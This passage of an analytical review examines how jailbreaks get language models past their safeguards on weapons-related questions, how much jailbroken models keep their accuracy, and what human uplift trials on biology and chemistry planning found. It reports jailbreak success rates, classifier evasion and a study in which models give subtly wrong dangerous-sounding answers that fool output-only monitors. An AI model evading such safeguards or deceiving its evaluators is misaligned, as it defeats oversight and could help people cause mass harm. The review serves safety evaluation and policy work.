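| NBC News | Weapons, poisons, fraud and other harms | Not described | One specialist read 10 answers | 0% to 97.2% |
| Conley and Chang | Many kinds of harm | Labels from Cisco's earlier testing, not rechecked | None reported | 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation |
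| Struppek and colleagues | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism | Not described | None reported | 98% to 100% under a jailbreak |
| Timm and colleagues | CBRN weapons, explosives, cyberattacks | An AI model, compared with people's labels on 600 answers | None; specialists reviewed half the questions | 0 to 385 universal jailbreaks out of 500 |

A model may discuss the general history of a weapon but refuse a technical question about it, so a test with more general questions will produce a higher failure rate. Some testers also choose questions because they expect models to fail on them. Conley and Chang did this for some sensitive subjects, and they point out that their rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

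The tests also use different judges, and a more lenient judge would report more successes from the same answers. Timm and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, score every answer. On 600 examples that people also scored, the model agreed with them 89% of the time. It rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. FAR.AI's counts for biology are therefore probably too low.

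The number of tries can matter more than either. Suppose a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. For the same jailbreak and model, a tester who allows one try per question will report a success rate of about 10%, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success will report about 65%.

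Real attempts are not fully independent. If the 10% rate arises because the jailbreak always works on one question in ten and never on the rest, repeating it won't raise the rate. Most cases probably fall between this and full independence, and published rates seldom show where. Cisco's rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and its test conversations contained nearly five attacks each on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

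A single success is also much less useful to someone with a long project than to a tester. Suppose a person needs answers to ten questions and can try each one up to ten times. With a 10% chance of success per try, the chance of getting all ten answers is only about 1.4%, and the person may have to send up to 100 suspicious messages from an account the developer can monitor. With a 75% chance per try, three tries per question would get all ten answers about 85% of the time. Ordinary success rates can hide this difference between occasional and consistent compliance, which is why FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks instead.

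FAR.AI's count leaves out jailbreaks that could still be very useful, such as one that works on 70% of biology questions. Comparisons between models are most reliable within a single study, where the questions and the judge are the same for every model. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from FAR.AI's table that Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but not to conclude from the separate studies that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is slightly easier to jailbreak than gpt-oss-120b.

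### From an answer to help

Even an accurate success rate would show only how often a model answered, not whether its answers were useful. NBC News was the only one of these testers to report a specialist's assessment of the answers. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 answers that gpt-oss-120b had given to questions about biological weapons. Many of the individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources, and Batalis thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. She also pointed out that much of what a chatbot offers is available through a search engine, because scientists publish detailed methods so that others can repeat their work.

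The jailbreak succeeded on this model at almost the highest rate in any of these tests, and it worked 97.2% of the time on the two gpt-oss models together. Even so, the ten answers that a specialist read would probably not have worked in practice. Ten is a very small sample, however, and the model dates from 2025, so newer models may connect the steps better.

Two outside experts rated each of FAR.AI's 180 most technical questions for whether it made scientific sense and whether it had any plausible innocent use. This makes the questions more credible than most, although the experts partly disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives. But red-teamers without expertise in the subject labelled the 600 answers. For technical questions, they counted an answer as a success if it was specific and consistent enough that an expert could have judged its accuracy, so a confident, detailed answer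 could count even if it was wrong.

The AI judge had a similar weakness. It compared each answer with a list of the harmful content that a good answer should contain, and FAR.AI built these lists from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers. If DeepSeek made a mistake, the list could include it, and a model that repeated the mistake would score better than one that avoided it. FAR.AI's counts are therefore good evidence that safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence that the answers were right.

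Struppek and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology and chemistry while jailbroken, which would mean a very small jailbreak tax. The jailbreak itself is therefore less likely to have made the answers less accurate. But the answers to dangerous questions may still have been poor, since a model can do well on ordinary biology questions and badly on practical planning, as the experts who tested Claude found.

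Seth Donoughe, director of AI at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told NBC News that a lack of access to experts had historically been a major obstacle for groups seeking biological weapons, and that leading models were greatly widening that access. On this view, one flawed set of instructions matters less because the user can keep asking the chatbot about anything unclear. Donoughe also said that carrying out such a project remains a major challenge. None of these outside tests can show how much being able to keep asking questions helps, because none of them gave a jailbroken model to a novice with a task to complete.

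### Open-weight models as a substitute for jailbreaking

Jailbreaks matter less to someone who can use an open-weight model, because they can remove its refusals or get a copy that someone else has altered. A developer can fix a weakness in a closed model such as Claude, which runs on the developer's own computers, but not in a copy already on someone else's computer.

FAR.AI's researchers themselves used the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful questions for their comparison. They chose open-weight models to rate the questions because closed models frequently refused. Some real users have likewise turned to a more permissive chatbot after another refused their questions.

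Unmodified open-weight models are not always easier to jailbreak through conversation than closed ones. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes an earlier test by the same Cisco team, in which the success rates of conversational attacks ranged from 25.86% for Google's open-weight model to 92.78% for Mistral's. That range overlaps heavily with the range in the later test of closed models. But a high refusal rate in an open-weight model protects only against users who don't modify it.

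A jailbreak of a closed model therefore gives a determined person only the help that the best open-weight model could not give. The closed model's safeguards matter more the further it is ahead of the open-weight model. If the two were equally capable, the safeguards would prevent very little, however well they worked. Published estimates of the gap between the best open-weight model and the best safeguarded closed model vary widely.

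In July 2026, the security company F5 Labs (2026) gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 51.1% on its capability scale, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. On F5's separate security scale, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08, the highest of the latest flagship models. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models are insecure, but that would not obviously bias the capability score.

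Government testers found a wider gap that same month. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes gave models a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Long tasks may separate models more than short ones because an early mistake can stop everything that follows. A weapons project is also a long task, so this measure might be the more informative of the two, although the skills are very different.

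Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described the model as near the frontier, but relied on Moonshot's own results. Outsiders could not yet check those results because the company had not published the model's files.

These estimates measure the gap in general ability or hacking, not in biology or chemistry, and an open-weight model could be months behind closed models in one area and level with them in another. The size of the gap also matters more for novel weapons, where even the best models still fall short of leading specialists, than for known ones. To help a novice with a known weapon, a model needs to reach a certain level of ability, and open-weight models can reach it while still trailing the best closed models. An open-weight model that matches Claude Opus 4 in biology raises the same concern that led Anthropic to strengthen its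 safeguards in 2025, however much better the newest closed models have become.

The computing power needed to run a very large model is some obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), far too many for an ordinary home computer, so a user would have to rent powerful machines or find a company that runs the model for customers. Such a company could monitor its customers and refuse service, but nothing about the model requires it to. Altering a model to stop it refusing requests may also damage its other abilities.

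Developers of open-weight models can also remove a dangerous ability before release, so that a user who strips out the refusals gets a model that is worse at the task, at least until someone trains the ability back in. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In FAR.AI's test of the same model, published 16 days later, the jailbreak still drew out harmful answers on chemical and biological attacks.

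## Experiments on whether a jailbroken model stays competent

A jailbreak might get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or surround it with other material, so the model has extra work to do before it can answer and may make mistakes. If jailbreaks reliably degrade answers, safeguards are useful even when attackers get past them, because better classifiers force attackers to use more elaborate jailbreaks, which would produce worse answers.

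Testing this with dangerous questions is difficult because someone has to judge whether the answers are right. Few red-teamers have the expertise, and automated judges tend to accept anything that sounds plausible. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated methods on 154 answers that models had written to sound harmful while containing errors. Each method counted more than half of them as successful jailbreaks, and one counted 95.5%. The paper's own method, which checks each step of an answer against the web, still accepted 42.2%. The researchers also applied it to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successes. For three of the benchmarks, the method rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers.

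Even a perfect judge could not tell whether the jailbreak caused a wrong answer, since the model might have made the same mistake without it.

### Harmless questions with known answers

Researchers get around both problems by using harmless questions whose answers they already know. They put the questions to the model normally, put them again under a jailbreak, and compare the scores. The usual measure of the jailbreak tax is relative degradation:

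relative degradation = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave graduate-level science questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It answered 64.6% correctly without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% with one, a drop of 25.5 percentage points, or 39.5% of its normal score.

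This measure can understate the damage on a multiple-choice test. The science questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 39.6 points above that level to 14.1, losing nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

### The first measurements

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named the effect in *The Jailbreak Tax* (April 2025). Models don't normally refuse harmless questions, which leaves a jailbreak nothing to overcome, so the team made models refuse some of them. It instructed three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 not to answer questions on biology or maths, and also trained the two smaller ones to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs or drug trafficking, and the model then refused 92.8% of them. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, the team also wrote versions about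 unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

The team then tried eight jailbreaks. The most damaging one reduced maths accuracy by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26%. These figures count only the questions a model answered, so refusals don't inflate them. How often a jailbreak worked was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy.

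In one of the team's examples, the model had to calculate how much more one worker would earn than another, with pay measured in kilograms of cargo. It correctly answered 20 kilograms when the question was harmless. When the question was about drug trafficking and the model was jailbroken, it gave a detailed explanation but misapplied some of the pay rises and answered 7 kilograms. A user who couldn't check the calculation would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

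The mildest jailbreaks left accuracy intact, so the models evidently still had the knowledge, and the losses came from the jailbreaks. Larger Llama models kept no more of their accuracy than smaller ones, which suggested that jailbreaks might still reduce accuracy as models improved.

A test of a stronger model in January 2026 also found large losses in accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, using the same graduate-level science questions as above. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. The first result is not far above guessing. But the difference worried the Anthropic team, because it suggested that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

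### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a much larger experiment in May 2026. They used 28 jailbreaks, including 15 from Anthropic's bug bounty, five from expert red-teaming organisations and eight that were already public. They tested five models, ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. All five tests were multiple-choice.

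| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Biology knowledge related to weapons (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Virology (VCT, text questions only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
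| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Average | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

The models in between follow the same trend. By the team's accuracy figures, the average loss was about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5, and 11% for Opus 4.6 without the maximum thinking setting.

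Nearly two thirds of the 7.7% comes from the cloning problems. On the other four tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost an average of only 3.5%. The cloning result is also a little misleading, because the relative loss grew with extra thinking even though the jailbroken model became more capable. Its score rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, while the normal model's score rose from 75.8% to 97.0%.

An attacker would care more about how capable the jailbroken model is than about how much capability it has lost. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still scored higher on average under jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. It also scored 87.3% on the science questions, compared with the 74.2% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an ordinary Opus 4, Anthropic's first model with stronger biological safeguards. The comparison is rough because the two teams prompted the models differently,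 but the gap is large. If a jailbreak reduces a model's performance only to that of a model one or two generations older, the reduction gives only temporary protection.

One likely reason Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement in larger models is that a model has to interpret a disguised question correctly before it can answer it. When Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the Claude models, they found that success at this step was strongly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.79), and that Opus 4.5 correctly interpreted some questions that Haiku 4.5 did not. The Llama models of 2024 may all have been too weak for size to make much difference. The jailbreaks were different too. Those that reduced accuracy most in the earlier study substantially altered the instructions, and a better model can't recover information missing from the question.

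### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on questions a model can answer from memory. To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy when answering immediately with their best accuracy using other prompts, most of which told them to reason first. The difference was about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. When jailbroken, the models lost an average of 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

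The team suggests that handling the jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. It did not test this explanation, but arithmetic shows how the errors could build up. If a jailbreak lowered the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, accuracy on a one-step question would fall by about 5% in relative terms. The chance of solving a problem with ten independent steps, all of which must be right, would fall from 60% to 35%, a relative loss of 42%.

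The evidence for the pattern is limited. Five tests are very few for a correlation, and they differ in subject and length as well as in how much reasoning they need. Haiku 4.5's scores fell a lot on all of them. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear rise in the jailbreak tax as maths problems got harder.

If the pattern is real, it matters a great deal for weapons, because planning a weapons project involves many steps that depend on one another. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this kind on a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual safeguards. The model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps by searching the web and delegating parts of the work to other agents. Without a jailbreak, it scored an average of 58.6% on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. On the multiple-choice tests, the same model had lost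 8% to 15%.

The 40% figure is the best evidence that the tax could still hinder someone who wants a model to do most of a project, but it could be too high or too low. The team had to adapt the jailbreaks to long tasks itself, and a skilled attacker might do this better. When a jailbreak depended on disguising the text, the agent also dropped the disguise in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its turns, which monitoring would probably have caught in a real product. Working partly in plain text may also have made the tasks easier, so a fully disguised agent might have done worse.

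The loss also varied widely around the average, from 1.7% under the mildest jailbreak to 75.6% under the most damaging. Dividing the project into short questions could avoid much of the loss, although novices often struggle to ask the right ones.

### The strongest attack

An attacker needs only one good jailbreak, so the best of the 28 matters more than their average. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers in 92% to 100% of cases, with little loss of accuracy (2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking).

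The team compared 135 variants of the attack and found no sign that those better at evading the classifier degraded the answers more. This weakens the hope that better classifiers will at least make jailbroken answers worse.

The 92% evasion rate is imprecise because it comes from only 25 harmful biology prompts, of which 23 got through. Even if the classifiers stopped one such request in ten on average, all 25 would get through in about 7% of such tests. The team counted how many harmful exchanges the classifier let through but measured accuracy on the harmless tests, so the experiment does not show that the answers to the harmful prompts were correct or useful.

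Most of the other jailbreaks would fail against current classifiers, regardless of how they affect the model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues reported in January that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an undefended model's. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

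Safeguards have also changed since the May experiment, and neither Fable 5's bug bounty nor FAR.AI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced a universal jailbreak. It is unclear whether the strongest attack from May would still work on these models. If it did, their greater general ability would be a reason to expect it to reduce their performance only slightly.

### How far the results apply to dangerous questions

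*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every monitor in the study that checked only a model's output, and more capable models were better at producing them. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak damages harmful and harmless answers equally. Harmless test questions would never trigger this behaviour, however, so the true loss of accuracy on dangerous questions could be higher than their tests show. Developers can hardly rely on this behaviour as a safeguard, because it varied unpredictably even between models of the same family.

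The test format may also make jailbroken models look more competent than they are. In many trials, the model had answer options to choose from, unlike someone planning a project. It received these options in plain text after its reasoning, so it could sometimes pick the right one without having understood the question.

For every jailbreak and test, the team tried ten prompt styles and counted only the best score. It did the same for the normal model, so the comparison is fair, and a persistent attacker would experiment too. But the team identified the best style by checking responses against the right answers, which a person asking about something dangerous wouldn't have. No style was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using a single style throughout would have lowered the score by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. A novice might therefore get somewhat worse answers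 than the published figures suggest.

### Safety cases and later evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models not count on jailbreaks to reduce a model's abilities much in a safety case. A developer that wants to claim a reduction should first test the particular model, jailbreak and task. This seems right even if the reported evasion rate is too high and the real tax is somewhat larger than 7.7%, because one effective jailbreak with a small tax is enough to refute the general claim that jailbreaks make models much less capable. The result also weakens a reassurance in Anthropic's own February risk report that most of the jailbreaks found by then appeared to make answers worse.

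The recommendation does not rule out that some jailbreaks are less dangerous because their output is poor. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which covers only cybersecurity, gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to sort the good output from the bad. In that case, the attacker would still need the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

The May experiment tested five models, all of them Claude. As of early December 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct replication on another company's models. The closest evidence is the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test from the same month, but Struppek and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the jailbroken model, so nobody can compare its small loss with Claude's.

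*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) described a narrower test of one type of jailbreak on two small Llama models. Accuracy stayed largely stable on six standard tests, except for one model on one test. Zhu and colleagues had also found that this type of jailbreak only slightly reduced the accuracy of any Claude model, weak or strong. Together, the two results suggest that the choice of jailbreak can matter as much as the model's ability.

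Open-weight models also vary in how much performance they lose when their refusals are removed. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point noted in 2026 that the altered models can perform measurably worse, but when Nikolić and colleagues added refusals to Llama models and then retrained them to undo those refusals, the models kept most of their accuracy.

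## Trials on written biology tasks

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do a task, which the model's own test scores do not show. One group does the task with a model and the internet, while a control group uses the internet alone. Graders score the answers or plans from both groups, and the difference in scores is the uplift. Random assignment should make the groups roughly equal in ability at the start, as long as they are large enough.

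Written tasks are cheaper than laboratory work and much safer, but they cannot show whether the resulting plans would work.

Anthropic generally gives its participants a helpful-only model, so they don't need a jailbreak. This approximates a jailbreak that always works and doesn't make the model less accurate. The strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested came close to that, but most jailbreaks would help a user less.

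### Two early trials

RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in early 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 experts, students and novices planned attacks. Scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with another. The participants used public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them.

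OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they could also reflect a real, modest effect. Newer models surpassed those in both trials long ago, so the results are a poor guide to current risk.

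### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues published a much more detailed study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in February 2026. Most of the researchers were at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of these, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them worked either with models or without them, and typically did one long coding task.

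The study used eight sets of tasks, with time limits ranging from 90 minutes per question to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the model group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. These models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best models.

Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% among novices with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. If the control group's true accuracy was 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with a model.

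That is a large improvement, but the assisted novices still got most of their answers wrong. The scoring was strict, because many questions required them to pick every correct statement from a list of up to ten.

| Task set | Novices with models | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.277 | Novices without models 0.051; experts 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | Novices without models 0.104; experts 0.310; models alone 0.411 on average |
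| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | Experts 0.325; models alone 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | Models alone 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | Models alone 0.107 on average, 0.211 at best |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.778 | Novices without models 0.167 |
| Long-form virology | 0.534 | Novices without models 0.582 |

The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, and the experts could not use a model or ask a colleague. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with a model and more time can outscore an expert on a written test, but not that the novice has become as capable as the expert.

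Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some participants probably overruled correct answers. On a multiple-choice test, a novice might have done best by copying the model's answer. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, but a few participants found some of its questions posted online in full, which might have helped them.

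The participants were also overconfident. When people with models were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Someone carrying out a real project would need to know which of their answers to trust.

### The task on which models did not help

Long-form virology had the 13-hour limit and most resembled planning a project, with six subtasks that built on one another. It was also the only task set on which the model group did no better than the control group. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the published paper the task was based on. People without a model therefore did not have to search for the most important source, and the task became a matter of understanding the paper.

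If that explanation is right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding information. But only about 15 people did this task, seven or eight per group, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The instructions also accidentally left out a section that participants needed. Some models refused to help, so the model group may have received less help than the models could give.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

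The paper's abstract says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, but the figure is actually the share whose notes were not marked as describing such difficulty. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more of free-form notes. The suggested topics included moments when the model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards specifically. An AI model then labelled the notes and marked 10.4% for "jailbreak difficulty", meaning that the writer described struggling with refusals or safety filters. The 89.6% therefore includes both people who met no refusals and people who met some but did not mention them.

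The percentages for the model group all correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the figure is probably not a share of people either. The team may have counted each person once per task set. If so, the AI model found complaints about safeguards in eight of 77 cases.

Some of the labels are also unreliable. The AI model applied a refusal label to 24.7% of cases in the model group and 22.1% in the control group, even though the control group had no model that could refuse them.

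Zhang and colleagues did not record whether any participants attempted a jailbreak. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which a model might answer without one. But when the team gave the long-form virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants who met a refusal could switch to another model.

The study suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered novices who had difficult dual-use questions and could choose among models. It did not test whether novices could have jailbroken a model that kept refusing, or obtained a weapons plan. The paper's conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations goes further than this evidence allows.

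### Developers' trials with novices

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed such a trial for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently did not count OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4.

In its trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days, and Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. Users of Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic later reported that the plans written with Claude 4 models also had substantially fewer critical failures (errors that would stop the plan from working). In March 2025, before those models came out, the company had said that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would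 make it fail in the real world.

A ratio such as 2.53 is hard to interpret without the two groups' scores. Because nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio cannot reach Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 if the control group averages more than about 36%. A small change in the scores of eight or ten control participants can also change the ratio a lot.

Anthropic has since run its trials mainly with people who have doctorates, apart from the STEM Fellows who tried Mythos 5.1. There is therefore little public evidence from controlled trials on how much the newest models help novices to plan.

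### Trials with trained biologists and chemists

Anthropic tested three models on the same virology task. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, using methods from the scientific literature. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point scheme with 18 critical requirements, and missing any one of these would make the procedure fail.

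| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but none of them wrote a complete protocol. The best attempt had two critical failures, the same as the best attempt with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average number of critical failures fell below 1.8.

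Even an average below 1.8 missed requirements could leave most protocols unworkable. If a biologist had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, and the requirements were independent, the chance of meeting all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. At Mythos Preview's rate of about 76% per requirement, it would be less than 1%. Real errors tend to cluster, so a few people may do much better than this suggests, but a model can still help with most steps without producing a plan that works. Once the failure rate per step is low, a further small improvement can make complete success much more likely.

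As in the Scale AI study, users added little to the model's score. Mythos Preview alone did at least as well as half of the biologists who used it.

In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed, and found technical gaps in even the best plans. They thought the results were similar overall to those with earlier models.

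Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with the five three-person teams whose plans all had critical gaps. The company calls these teams non-expert, but each had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models, so they are a poor stand-in for a single novice. The teams reported the least uplift for acquisition and production. All five chose the same general type of agent, which fits the experts' complaint that the model produced few new ideas.

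A parallel trial covered chemistry. Seven chemists with PhDs worked separately with Mythos 5, while three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over those three, and the participants mostly rated it as moderate. The plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested assumptions and on scaling up production, a problem the model could not solve. Only trained chemists could have carried out its general instructions for larger-scale work.

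The latest model, Mythos 5.2, was tested in two planning exercises with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders had not yet given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated one. But 13 participants in the first exercise and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. Their equivalent estimate for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

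As of November 2026, the best available model saved skilled people a great deal of time but did not get them to a plan that graders considered feasible. These exercises concern Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, however, so a low feasibility score doesn't rule out better results on a known weapon, where much of the method is already published.

### Help with refining a plan

Some questions in the Scale AI study are relevant to refining an approach. The VCT tests whether people can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure or how to fix it, and models raised novices' scores from 0.051 to 0.277. But each question contained an accurate description of the problem and a list of possible answers, which a novice with a real project would not have.

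When two models disagreed about whether a particular step would cause trouble, one participant did outside research to settle it, according to their notes. In the model group, 83.1% tried to check answers in some way. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models made participants 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error, with an interval of 6 to 67 points. The corrections were identified by the same AI labelling that produced the 89.6% figure. The unadjusted rates differ much less, at 16.9% of cases with models and 10.3% without.

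Anthropic's trials suggest that how much a model helps refine a plan depends heavily on the user. Most of the defence and virology experts who tested Mythos Preview could use it to develop a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. The biologists without that background could not, and graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated the biologists' unworkable ideas without questioning them. The two results are not directly comparable, because the experts rated their own plans while outside graders rated the biologists' plans.

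Specialists kept a smaller advantage in the defensive crop exercise with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that they spotted a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Spotting a problem might not always be enough to correct it, because reviewers found that the previous model, Mythos 5, recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes.

None of these trials gave two groups the same faulty long plan and compared how well one group repaired it with a model and the other without. That would test the ability to refine a plan more directly than asking people to write one from scratch, because a person who fails at the first stage never reaches the refining stage.

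### Graders, small groups and expectations

Most tasks in the Scale AI study had fixed answers, whereas experts have to judge a weapons plan. They can compare it with the published literature and their own experience, but they cannot test whether it works. Its style might also influence them. People with models in the Scale AI study wrote longer responses with more step-by-step lists, and a plan written that way could look more thorough than it is or reveal which group its author was in.

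The evaluations that Anthropic relies on for novel weapons have no clear pass mark either. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* argues that they have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal tests. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher score would have changed the decision.

Participants' own ratings of uplift are weaker evidence than graders' scores. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where they knew least. One warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. A novice could therefore rate a model as very helpful even if the plan it produced was certain to fail.

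The groups are also small. Biologists did worse on the virology task with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, probably because of chance or different trial conditions rather than because the newer model was less capable. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days.

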